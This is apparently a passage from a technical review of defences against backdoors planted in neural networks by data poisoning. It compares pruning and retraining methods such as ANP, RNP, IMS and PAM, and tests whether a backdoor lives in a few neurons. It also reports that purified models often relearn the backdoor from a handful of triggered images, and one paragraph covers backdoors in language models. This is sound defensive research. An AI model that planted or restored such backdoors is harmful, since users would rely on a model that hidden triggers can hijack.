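Fine-tuning needed the perturbation to remove the BadNets and Blend backdoors, but plain fine-tuning was enough for the other three attacks. The repair tests on Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet used only those three attacks, so they don't show that the perturbation helps on larger images. In those tests, BAN kept ASR below 3% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 to 8.5 points.

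In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the Blend attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.24% after ANP with its default settings and 1.04% after BAN. Wu and Wang had reported 0.46% for ANP on this attack. A low ASR after BAN shows only that the original trigger rarely works, and Abad and colleagues could still reach the target class with other perturbations.

### RNP: forget, then recover

Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) damages a copy of the model on purpose and looks at which neurons get in the way of its recovery. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, describe this procedure:

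1. Use gradient ascent on the clean set to make the copy forget its ordinary task, changing every weight. Stop when accuracy falls to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.
2. Freeze the damaged weights and give each neuron a mask of 1.
3. Train only the masks to lower the loss on the same images, keeping each mask between 0 and 1.
4. Return to the original model and delete the neurons with the lowest masks, stopping once clean accuracy has fallen by about 2 points.

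Clean images barely activate the backdoor neurons, so the first step mostly damages the neurons used for ordinary recognition. The damaged copy then tends to assign clean images to the target class. The masks in step 3 can only weaken neurons, not repair the damaged weights. One effective way to lower the loss is to weaken the neurons that push a frog photograph towards "airplane", so their mask values fall.

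Li and colleagues argue instead that recovery repurposes the backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. This is hard to reconcile with the low mask values, because a neuron that helped to classify clean images should keep a high value.

Both explanations depend on the backdoor surviving the first step. In tests with ten attacks, the damaged model's predictions always revealed the target class, whereas Neural Cleanse found SIG's target only 15% of the time. However, class 0 was the target in every attack, and the results include no clean model for comparison. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) also object that Li and colleagues did not test this bias towards the target class in a wide enough range of settings.

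Forgetting and recovery are both necessary. When Li and colleagues skipped forgetting on a BadNets model, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100%. When they skipped recovery and pruned the neurons that had changed least, ASR fell to zero, but clean accuracy also fell, to 40.5%. Recovery also has to work on whole neurons, because retraining individual weights can undo the forgetting without exposing the backdoor.

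Given 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, RNP reduced average ASR across twelve attacks to 5.03% and kept average clean accuracy at 92.18%. ANP's averages were 14.25% and 90.64%. Much of the gap in ASR comes from one attack, FC, which makes the features of poisoned images resemble those of another class. ANP left its ASR at 74.75%, while RNP reduced it to 1.80%. Without FC, the averages are 5.3% for RNP and 8.7% for ANP. ANP did better on Input-Aware, with an ASR of 9.20% compared with RNP's 15.24%.

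RNP usually deletes fewer neurons than ANP, for example 41 instead of 94 on BadNets. But the result depends heavily on the pruning threshold, as the BadNets model shows:

| Mask threshold | Neurons pruned | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 100 | 93.39 |
| 0.60 | 11 | 95.50 | 92.84 |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81 | 92.80 |
| 0.70 | 41 | 0.20 | 92.22 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0 | 91.17 |
| 0.80 | 178 | 0 | 86.92 |

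Li and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.4 and 0.7, but the tested values below 0.7 left this backdoor mostly or fully working. A defender willing to lose only one point of accuracy would have stopped at 0.65, where the ASR was 81%.

RNP also works less well when the attacker poisons few images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it reduced the ASR of BadNets to 5.29%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.67% to 84.8%. With 250 poisoned images, accuracy fell to 56.32%. Li and colleagues suggest that backdoor neurons are harder to distinguish from ordinary ones in a lightly poisoned network. More clean data can also lower accuracy. On Input-Aware and CLB, accuracy after repair fell from nearly 90% to less than 30% as the clean set grew to 5,000 images, perhaps because more forgetting makes useful neurons more likely to be pruned.

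### FMP: one altered image per feature map

Huang and Bu (2023), in *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor*, test neurons by changing the input images. A feature map is the output of one convolutional neuron. For each map, their method, FMP, changes every pixel of each clean image by about 1/255 in the direction that most alters the map's output. FMP then deletes the 1/64 of the network's maps whose altered images cause the most errors, and fine-tunes what is left. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell to 2.86%, compared with 53.78% after fine-tuning alone. The best evidence that deletion helps comes from the Blend attack, where fine-tuning alone left ASR at 95.63% and FMP reduced it to 6.44%. Huang and Bu varied the number of deleted maps only on BadNets, where fine-tuning alone had already reduced ASR to 1.51%, so their test doesn't show how many maps FMP must delete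 to remove a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. It does show that deleting too many maps harms clean accuracy, which was 65.57% after half of them were removed.

### IMS: a mask and its inverse

ANP and RNP learn one mask that should remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) introduced invertible masking using selection (IMS), which also learns an inverse mask that should keep the backdoor and remove ordinary recognition. If a neuron belongs to the backdoor, the trigger should stop working under the mask and keep working under the inverse.

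Most neurons may serve both tasks, so IMS learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each neuron. One, *a*, determines which version of the network keeps the neuron. The other, *s*, determines whether both do:

mask = σ(20(*a* − 0.5)) + *s*·σ(20(0.5 − *a*))

inverse mask = σ(20(0.5 − *a*)) + *s*·σ(20(*a* − 0.5))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which is close to 0 for large negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones. Three cases show how this works:

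| *a* | *s* | Mask | Inverse mask | Role of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Ordinary recognition |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Suspected backdoor |
| Any | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shared |

The masks scale the neurons but leave the original weights unchanged, so the defender can switch between the two versions at any time.

Training starts with clean images. IMS adjusts *a* and *s* until the masked network agrees with the original model and the inverse-masked network disagrees with it. It then alternates between two problems:

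1. In the inner problem, it looks for a perturbation of each clean image that changes the original model's prediction and leads the inverse-masked network to the same new prediction. Since that network lacks neurons that ordinary recognition needs, the perturbation has to work through the shared and suspected backdoor neurons.
2. In the outer problem, it adjusts *a* and *s* so that the masked network ignores these perturbations, while keeping the earlier requirements.

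SAU also looks for perturbations that lead two models to the same mistake, but its second model is the one being repaired, and its outer step changes the weights. In most IMS tests, the perturbed images were classified as the target class more often than chance, and ASR after repair tended to be lower when this happened more often. The starting masks also affect the result. On traffic signs, Input-Aware's ASR after repair was 56.1% without the first stage and 1.1% with it.

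The published equations and algorithm for IMS appear to contain errors that would affect anyone reimplementing it. A penalty meant to prevent excessive pruning pushes *s* towards 0, which makes more neurons eligible for pruning. The algorithm also replaces *s* with *a* after every update.

Dunnett and colleagues tested IMS on 288 combinations of attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning rate. They compared it with methods including ANP, SAU and FT-SAM, which fine-tunes all the weights while adversarially perturbing them. The table gives medians. "Accuracy lost" is the percentage of the model's original clean accuracy that the repair removed. "Shortfall" is how far accuracy on triggered images remained below the original clean accuracy, as a percentage of that original accuracy.

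| Clean images per class | Measure | ANP | IMS | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ASR | 51.4 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Accuracy lost | 0.0 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 23.5 |
| 2 | Shortfall | 65.8 | 38.9 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| 10 | ASR | 25.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | Accuracy lost | 0.0 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | Shortfall | 58.5 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 42.1 |
| 100 | ASR | 16.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | Accuracy lost | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
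| 100 | Shortfall | 56.9 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 37.1 |

With 2 or 10 images per class, IMS was the best of the four at restoring correct answers on triggered images. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better on all three measures. With two images per class, IMS reduced accuracy by 17.3% of its original value, while ANP did not reduce it, though Dunnett and colleagues call IMS's extra accuracy loss compared with other pruning methods marginal.

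Some failures are also not visible in the medians. On traffic signs, raising the penalty weight on *s* from 10 to 15 increased Input-Aware's ASR from 1.1% to 52.1%. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, BadNets still had a median ASR of 63.0% after repair with 100 images per class. Dunnett and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the ImageNette tests that IMS scales well to larger images.

### Deleting neurons or retraining them

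Deletion often appears to reduce accuracy less than retraining does, but sometimes only because it has removed very little. In the same 288 settings, with 100 images per class, RNP had a median accuracy loss of zero but a median ASR of 80.6%, probably because its threshold left most of the backdoor neurons in place. The accuracy lost in retraining depends more on the amount of clean data. FT-SAM's median accuracy loss fell from 19.0% with two images per class to zero with 100, because a larger clean set makes the network less likely to overfit to a few images.

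Fine-tuning after deletion can recover some of the lost accuracy. On the BadNets model with 250 poisoned images, it raised accuracy after RNP from 56.32% to 77.29%. But on the model with a poisoning rate of 10%, it also raised ASR from 0.20% to 3.78%.

A change in pruning threshold that removes only a handful more neurons can eliminate a working backdoor, as in RNP's BadNets test. Retraining seems to change the model more gradually. As *BAN*'s learning rate increased from 0.001 to 0.02, clean accuracy fell from 93.57% to 90.05% and average ASR stayed between 1.9% and 2.9%. But that test used BppAttack, which plain fine-tuning also removes, so the settings may matter more for a backdoor that is harder to remove.

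How well both approaches work depends on the network's architecture. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact image network, ANP reduced the clean accuracy of a BadNets model from 76.74% to 34.31%, and RNP reduced it to 65.62%. Li and colleagues suspect that such networks have too few spare neurons for pruning to separate the backdoor from ordinary recognition. Retraining is also less effective on some networks. On a Swin transformer, an image network built around attention, BAN reduced the success rate of BadNets to 2.91% but left that of Blend at 26.20%. IMS removed BadNets and BppAttack from another image transformer, but Input-Aware still succeeded about 67% of the time with 100 images per class.

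These methods need further changes to work on language models, where a backdoor can alter a whole passage of generated text rather than a single label. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for words that act like triggers, then prune the neurons most closely tied to them. Across six language models, pruning about 0.1% of neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% relative to its original level and preserved an average of 97% of ordinary performance.

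## Whether a backdoor sits in a few neurons

ANP, RNP and FMP use different criteria to find backdoor neurons, but all three depend on such neurons existing. In the weak version of this localisation hypothesis, a few neurons are enough to carry the trigger's effect through the network. In the strong version, those neurons also carry nothing else, so deleting them leaves ordinary recognition intact. Pruning needs something close to the strong version, because it has to remove the backdoor while keeping the model usable.

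Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, define a backdoor neuron by the effect of deleting it. Let *L* be the average loss on triggered images with their correct labels, which is high while the backdoor works. The sensitivity of neuron *k* in model *F* is

αₖ = *L*(*F*) − *L*(*F*₋ₖ)

where *F*₋ₖ is the model without that neuron. Neurons whose sensitivity exceeds a threshold count as backdoor neurons. Zheng and colleagues assume that a backdoored model has at least one such neuron for some threshold above zero, and they call this a prerequisite for all pruning defences. The assumption is much weaker than either version of the hypothesis, because a single neuron with a tiny effect would satisfy it.

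The definition uses loss rather than ASR because deleting a neuron that contributes to the backdoor can leave ASR unchanged. In the earlier example, ten neurons each added 2.8 to the "airplane" score of a triggered frog photograph, raising it to 29, compared with 5 for "frog". Deleting one neuron lowers the loss from about 24 to 21.2, but the model still predicts "airplane". The defender has to delete nine of the ten before the model predicts "frog".

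### Neurons that react to the trigger

Another paper by the same group, *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), measures how strongly each convolutional neuron, or channel, reacts to the trigger. The trigger-activated change (TAC) of channel *k* is

TACₖ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖*F*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) − *F*ₖ(*T*(*x*ᵢ))‖

where *F*ₖ is the channel's output and *T* adds the trigger. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, some layers had a few channels with a far higher TAC than the rest. A defender can't compute TAC without the trigger. It also shows only that a channel reacts, and the reaction may have no influence on the prediction.

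The work on pre-activations goes further, because it also tests deletion. A neuron's pre-activation is the highest value in its feature map before the activation function. In ordinary neurons, clean and triggered images give nearly the same distribution of pre-activations. In backdoor neurons, they form two separate humps, which Zheng and colleagues model as

(1 − ρ)·*N*(μ, σ²) + ρ·*N*(μ̂, σ̂²)

Here ρ is the poisoning rate and *N* is a normal distribution. The mean is μ for clean images and μ̂ for triggered ones, and the two means are far apart only in backdoor neurons.

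Two pruning methods follow from this. Entropy-based pruning (EP) requires the poisoned training data. It deletes neurons whose standardised pre-activations have unusually low entropy, because a two-humped distribution has less entropy than a normal one with the same variance. BatchNorm statistics pruning (BNP) requires only the model and some clean images. BatchNorm layers store each neuron's mean and variance from training, when some of the images had triggers. BNP deletes the neurons whose stored statistics differ most from those on clean images, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

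Suppose clean images give a neuron a mean of 0, triggered images give it a mean of 5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 3.25, which gives a divergence of 0.28 from the clean distribution. At 1%, the divergence is 0.012, so the same neuron is much harder to spot.

With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and a poisoning rate of 10%, BNP reduced the ASR of seven attacks to between 0.64% and 7.03%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.85 points. Zheng and colleagues also varied each method's threshold until ASR fell below 10%, and counted the deleted neurons:

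| Attack | EP | BNP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 7 | 10 | 235 |
| Blend | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| Label-consistent | 19 | 71 | 256 |
| Refool | 79 | 6 | 186 |
| Input-Aware | 10 | 6 | 36 |
| WaNet | 43 | 13 | 3 |

For every attack, at least one method needed to delete no more than 19 of the network's 4,810 neurons to remove the backdoor, and this lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Small, dispensable groups of neurons therefore exist, which is good evidence for the strong version of the claim in these networks.

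The table also shows why failed pruning doesn't prove that a backdoor is spread across many neurons. Against the all-to-all attack, ANP deleted 235 neurons and reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 80%, although seven well-chosen deletions would have been enough.

*BadActs* (2024) reports that backdoor-related neurons in text models also have unusual activation distributions. Instead of deleting these neurons, it moves abnormal activations back into the range seen on clean inputs.

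### The layer matters

How concentrated a backdoor looks depends on the layer. In a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.43% by deleting two neurons in the second layer. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer still left an ASR of 4.42% and lowered accuracy.

A few neurons in an early layer may detect the trigger's shape, and later layers may then spread that signal across many neurons. If a layer spreads the signal evenly over 512 neurons, deleting 150 of them removes only 29% of it. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for at least one layer than for every layer.

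### Entangled features at low poisoning rates

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that backdoors become harder to separate from ordinary features when the attacker poisons fewer images. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, then tried to repair them by fine-tuning either the whole network or only its final layer. Fine-tuning the final layer alone brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% at poisoning rates of 10% and above, but both methods mostly failed at lower rates.

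They then plotted the features of models with a Blend backdoor in two dimensions. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed their own cluster. At 1%, they mixed with real images of the target class. If a triggered frog has the same features as a real airplane, any final layer that classifies the airplane correctly will also classify the frog as an airplane, so the repair has to change the features.

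To test this, Min and colleagues replaced the final layer's weights with random ones. In one version they then trained the whole network, and in the other they froze the random layer and trained only the layers below it, which forces the features to change. The table gives ASR at a 1% poisoning rate, with average clean accuracy in the last row. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | No defence | Final layer only | Whole network | Random final layer, whole network | Random final layer, frozen |
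|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 99.83 | 16.72 | 3.18 |
| Blend | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 | 61.23 | 8.50 |
| SSBA | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 | 21.04 | 5.58 |
| Label-consistent | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 | 89.86 | 64.97 |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.70 | 94.25 | 92.58 | 93.58 | 91.82 |

Freezing a random layer works best but costs the most accuracy. Feature shift tuning (FST), the paper's proposed method, trains all the weights and minimises

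ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + α⟨*w*, *w*₀⟩, with ‖*w*‖ = ‖*w*₀‖

where *w*₀ is the backdoored model's final-layer weights and *w* is their replacement, which starts out random. The inner product penalises a final layer that resembles the old one, so the features have to adapt to a new one. The constraint on length stops the optimiser from lowering the penalty simply by making *w* larger. Min and colleagues report that FST remained effective across their attacks and poisoning rates, and with as few as 50 clean images.

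These results count against repairs that rely on separable features in the last layer, but they don't rule out a backdoor that sits in a few neurons. Groups that are separate in 512 dimensions can overlap in a two-dimensional plot, and features that overlap in the last layer may still depend on a few neurons in earlier layers. At a poisoning rate of 1%, EP reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.94% to 0.91% while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, although fine-tuning had almost no effect on that attack in Min and colleagues' tests.

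### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, give a more general account of when defences fail. They observed that networks learn a backdoor before they learn the ordinary task. After ten epochs of training on CIFAR-10, ASR was already at least 93% for every attack, while clean accuracy was between 68% and 82%. They therefore treat training as two tasks in sequence (Zhu and colleagues later added unlearning as a third) and measure two properties of the result.

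Orthogonality is measured by the angle between two average gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, one from a batch of 1,024 clean images and the other from a batch of triggered images. At 90°, a small training step on one task has no effect on the other. Zhang and colleagues treat about 70° as orthogonal in practice. They argue that a large angle makes backdoor neurons easier to separate from ordinary ones.

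Linearity measures how closely the outputs of the suspected backdoor neurons follow a linear function of their inputs. Zhang and colleagues take the 3% of neurons that contribute most on triggered images, add random noise to their inputs, and fit a linear regression to the resulting changes in their outputs. The score is the regression's *R*², where 1 means a perfectly linear response. This measure assumes some localisation, because it selects the same share of neurons for every attack.

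The next table shows both properties and the ASR after three defences on CIFAR-10. Lira generates faint noise as its trigger, Instagram applies a photo filter, and Composite uses a combination of ordinary features. ASR was at least 94% before repair in every case.

| Attack | Angle | Linearity | ASR after fine-pruning (%) | ASR after NAD (%) | ASR after ANP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.51 | 0.87 | 3.80 |
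| Blend | 72.6° | 1.00 | 5.93 | 2.22 | 14.10 |
| Lira | 72.8° | 1.00 | 60.37 | 100 | 21.69 |
| SIG | 72.2° | 0.77 | 79.08 | 96.47 | 0.88 |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.86 | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| Instagram | 62.4° | 0.82 | 0.58 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| Refool | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.87 | 99.01 | 94.27 |
| Composite | 43.0° | 0.68 | 91.27 | 93.89 | 94.90 |

Composite fits the theory well. Its angle is close to the 42° of a model with no backdoor, and pruning barely affected it. Its trigger consists of features the model needs anyway, so there may be no dispensable neurons to delete. The other attacks fit less well. Instagram and Refool have almost the same scores, but all three defences removed Instagram and none removed Refool. Lira scores high on both properties, yet fine-pruning and NAD failed to remove it.

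Using a linear approximation of the network, Zhang and colleagues prove that learning the clean task leaves the backdoor unchanged if the clean and backdoor tasks are orthogonal. By the same argument, fine-tuning on clean images would leave it unchanged. High orthogonality should therefore help pruning but hinder plain fine-tuning, although Zhang and colleagues expect it to help unlearning defences as well.

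Varying a single attack gives better evidence than comparing unrelated ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained a patch trigger to work only on images of one class, the angle fell from about 79° to about 50°. Fine-pruning left an ASR of 50.12% when the trigger made the network classify cats as frogs, but only 7.23% and 9.10% for two other pairs of classes with similar angles. A trigger that works only together with cat features probably shares neurons with ordinary recognition, but the angle doesn't show how much that sharing will protect the backdoor from fine-pruning.

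Zhang and colleagues also found that the poisoning rate made little difference, which seems to contradict Min and colleagues. For patch and Blend triggers at a rate of 1%, fine-pruning and NAD reduced ASR to below 6%. But these repairs lowered clean accuracy by four to six points, while Min and colleagues concentrated on repairs that kept accuracy around 92%. Part of the disagreement may be about how much accuracy a defender should give up.

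### A direction instead of a set of neurons

A backdoor could also be a direction in feature space, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which all other weights are zero. The idea is natural for linear models, where *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) plants a backdoor with one poisoned example placed along a chosen direction. In deep networks, Abad and colleagues found that pushing clean features along the backdoor direction was enough to make the network predict the target class. If the backdoor depends on that direction, removing the direction should also stop the trigger from working.

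*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tested this under conditions that favour the defender. It used 5,000 pairs of clean and triggered images to find the main directions in which the trigger moves a ResNet-18's final features, and removed those directions from the features of new images. The best setting was always to remove one direction completely. This reduced ASR to 13.9% for BadNets, but left it at 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for Blend and 94.1% for SIG.

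Yu then tried LEACE, a standard method for erasing a concept from a model's features. It changes the features just enough that no linear classifier can distinguish triggered ones from clean ones. Average ASR fell only from 99.5% to 99.2%. A second erasure method, which edits the final layer's weights, also had almost no effect.

Yu's explanation is that the trigger's direction is nearly parallel to the final layer's weights for the target class, with a cosine between 0.93 and 0.97. Removing too little of that direction leaves the prediction unchanged, and removing too much damages recognition of real airplanes. He also reports that a quantity called the logit-triplet gap predicts when removal works, and that its correlation with the share of predictions that change is −0.98. But this gap is the target class's remaining lead over the highest-scoring other class after the edit, so a strong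 correlation follows almost by definition and doesn't explain why the target class stays ahead.

LEACE may also have failed simply because it did not move triggered images far enough. It gives triggered and clean features the same average, which lies halfway between the two original averages when the groups are of equal size. A triggered frog moved to the halfway point could still be on the "airplane" side of the decision boundary, so making triggered images indistinguishable from clean ones does not necessarily undo the trigger's effect. Accuracy on real airplanes rose from 96.9% to 99.6%, which is consistent with an edit that pushes clean images towards that class.

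A direction describes what the trigger does to the last layer's features, but removing it doesn't necessarily work better than pruning neurons. Removing one left Blend's ASR at 88.8%, while pruning two neurons in Zheng and colleagues' model brought it below 10%. The two experiments used different models, but pruning also has the advantage that it can act on earlier layers, where the trigger's signal has not yet merged with the target class's features.

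### What InstantForget does instead

InstantForget leaves the weights alone and edits suspicious features while the model is running:

1. Compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the final features on 2,000 clean images.
2. For each new input with features *h*, compute (*h* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ), which measures how unusual the features are.
3. If the result is above a threshold that 10% of clean images exceed, replace *h* with the average features of clean images from outside the target class.
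4. Pass the features to the final layer.

This reduced average ASR to 7.1% across BadNets, Blend, WaNet and SIG. WaNet had the highest ASR, at 27.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the target class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%.

At the recommended setting, InstantForget gives every flagged image the same features and therefore the same prediction. The backdoor remains in the network and works again as soon as the defender switches InstantForget off. The defender also needs to know the target class, and Yu chose the method's settings using triggered images.

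InstantForget depends on triggered features looking unusual. It flagged only 10% of triggered images on VGG16 and 27% on EfficientNet-B0. The main tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, at which Min and colleagues had found that triggered features were clearly separate, so triggered images may be harder to flag at lower rates. Yu also built an attack that trains triggered features to stay near the centre of the clean ones. InstantForget still flagged 97% of these images, but ASR remained at 99.6%. Since all flagged images end up at the same point, the attacked model must have assigned that point to the target class.

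### When pruning should work

Pruning should work when the trigger's effect passes through a small group of neurons in some layer and the model can do without them. The defender's selection rule also has to rank these neurons above useful ones, with a threshold high enough to include nearly all of them. Patch and blended triggers in a ResNet usually meet these conditions. Triggers that consist of ordinary features, or that work only together with the features of one class, often don't. Backdoors in compact networks such as EfficientNet-B0 are also difficult to prune.

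Successful pruning doesn't prove that the backdoor was only in the deleted neurons. Suppose the defender deletes nine of the ten neurons in the earlier example. The remaining neuron adds 2.8 to the "airplane" score, bringing it to 3.8. This is below the "frog" score of 5, so the attack fails. But if the attacker strengthens the trigger so that the neuron's weighted input rises from 2 to 3, the neuron adds 4.8. The "airplane" score is then 5.8, and the attack works again.

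Deleting neurons can also stop a backdoor by removing one step of a longer computation while leaving the other steps in place. A more convincing test of the weak version would copy the suspect neurons' activations from a triggered image into the model's run on a clean one. If the prediction changes to the target class, those neurons are enough to carry the backdoor. Repeating the test with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers would show whether the result is specific to the suspect neurons. The strong version also requires that deleting the suspect neurons leaves predictions on clean images unchanged.

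## Whether the backdoor is removed or only suppressed

Researchers have looked for remnants of the backdoor in purified models by retraining them on a few triggered images, comparing their activations with those of the original backdoored model, and altering the trigger slightly to see whether it works again. All of these tests require the true trigger, so researchers can use them to grade a defence, but an ordinary defender, who doesn't know the trigger, can't use them to check a repair.

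### Retuning a purified model

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues trained purified models for five more epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. All the images were clean except for a few that had the trigger and the attacker's label: five in the BadNets test, one in Blend, ten in SSBA and two in label-consistent. If a purified model learns the backdoor from so few examples much faster than a model that never had it, something from the original training probably remains.

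The number of triggered images has to be small, because ten BadNets images would be enough to raise a clean model's ASR significantly. Min and colleagues also retuned two reference models, one that had never been poisoned and one that had gone through exact purification. For exact purification, they fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs with the true trigger on a tenth of the clean set, using correct labels throughout. The table shows ASR percentages for ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate. FST is feature shift tuning, an earlier method from the same group.

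| Model | Average before retuning | BadNets after | Blend after | SSBA after | Label-consistent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.72 | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 1.34 | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| ANP | 1.48 | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 2.88 | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 3.02 | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 |
| FST | 0.66 | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
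| BTI-DBF | 1.55 | 100 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 |

Across all the settings tested, ASR recovered by an average of about 82 percentage points after ANP and 85 after FST. A few backdoors did not return. With only 1% of the training data poisoned, the Blend attack's ASR after ANP and retuning was 0.82%, lower than the clean model's 2.77%. On ResNet-50, BadNets' ASR after I-BAU and retuning was only 17.94%, compared with 100% on ResNet-18.

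These results are strong evidence that most purified models differ from clean ones in a way that favours the backdoor. They don't show that an attacker could exploit the purified model as it stands, because retuning changes its weights. The danger is more direct when a user fine-tunes a purified model on new data to which the attacker can add a few triggered images.

Pruning may leave the backdoor especially easy to restore. In networks with BatchNorm, ANP sets a suspect neuron's scale γ to zero but keeps the weights that detect the trigger. If retuning raises γ again, the neuron responds to the trigger again without having to relearn it. Deleting the neuron from the network would prevent this.

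The low figures for exact purification may also mean that the model learned to resist the trigger without returning to its unpoisoned state, because exact purification trains the model to ignore the same trigger that retuning then tries to teach. In three of the four main CIFAR-10 settings, the purified model's average ASR after retuning was slightly lower than that of the clean model, which had not been through any defence. A clean model repaired with ANP or I-BAU would be a closer comparison, because it would show whether the repair itself makes new shortcuts easier to learn.

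### Interpolating between backdoored and purified weights

To explain why exact purification holds up better, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each purified model, *W*₁, with those of the backdoored model, *W*₀:

*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)·*W*₀ + *t*·*W*₁

The mixture is the purified model at *t* = 1 and the backdoored model at *t* = 0. With exact purification, the trigger kept failing until *t* fell below about 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. At some point below *t* = 0.5, the attack success rate had already passed 20% with the other defences but was still at most 2% with exact purification. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed as *t* varied.

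Suppose a model has a single weight, which is 0 in the backdoored model, and the trigger stops working once the weight reaches 2. A defence that moves the weight to 4 passes that point halfway there (*t* = 0.5), and one that moves it to 10 passes it a fifth of the way there (*t* = 0.2). Both defended models have an ASR of zero, but retuning has to undo a change of 2 in the first and 8 in the second. Min and colleagues argue that existing defences stop too early, where the trigger fails but the model is still close to the backdoored one.

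The test measures distance only as a fraction of each path. If a defence moved the weights in a more effective direction, it could cross at *t* = 0.2 after a much shorter distance, and retuning would then only need to reverse a small change. Retuning also doesn't have to follow the straight line.

Min and colleagues also conclude that backdoored and purified models lie in separate loss basins divided by a barrier. A barrier usually means that the error is higher between two models than at either one. Here the error on triggered images, measured as 1 − ASR (attack success rate), is near zero for the backdoored model and near 100% for the purified one. It has to rise somewhere between them, so the rise alone doesn't establish a barrier.

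### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues' own defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move the model further from its backdoored state. It trains on clean images and on triggered images reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels, and minimises

ℓ(*f*(*x*; *W* + ρ·*d*/‖*d*‖), *y*), where *d* = *W*₀ − *W*

Each update has three steps:

1. Take a step of length ρ from the current weights *W* towards the backdoored weights *W*₀.
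2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Apply the gradient to *W* itself.

In the one-weight example, ordinary training on triggered images could stop as soon as the weight reached 2. With ρ = 3, PAM computes the loss at a weight 3 lower than the current one, so the loss stays high until the current weight reaches 5. The published algorithm starts with *W* = *W*₀, so *d* is zero and has no direction, and an implementation has to handle the first step separately.

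The next table gives average ASR percentages, and the last column gives PAM's change in clean accuracy in percentage points. The poisoning rate was 5%.

| Dataset and network | PAM before retuning | PAM after retuning | Exact purification after retuning | Accuracy change with PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.24 | 4.55 | 2.22 | −1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.23 | 4.97 | 3.25 | −1.76 |
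| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 1.43 | 4.52 | 2.18 | −1.84 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −3.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.56 | 7.48 | 0.88 | −4.87 |

PAM comes close to exact purification on CIFAR-10 but less close on Tiny ImageNet, where SSBA recovered to 14.26%. Min and colleagues report an average below 4.5% after retuning on all three datasets, but their Tiny ImageNet results contradict this.

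PAM's success depends on ρ. Against Blend, ASR after retuning fell from 33.29% at ρ = 0.1 to 10.06% at 0.3, 2.69% at 0.5 and 0.30% at 0.9, while clean accuracy before retuning fell from 94.03% to 91.99% over the same range. Min and colleagues recommend raising ρ until accuracy falls to a chosen limit, such as 92%. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, however, they used 0.5 for Blend and SSBA and 0.9 for the other two attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose ρ this way.

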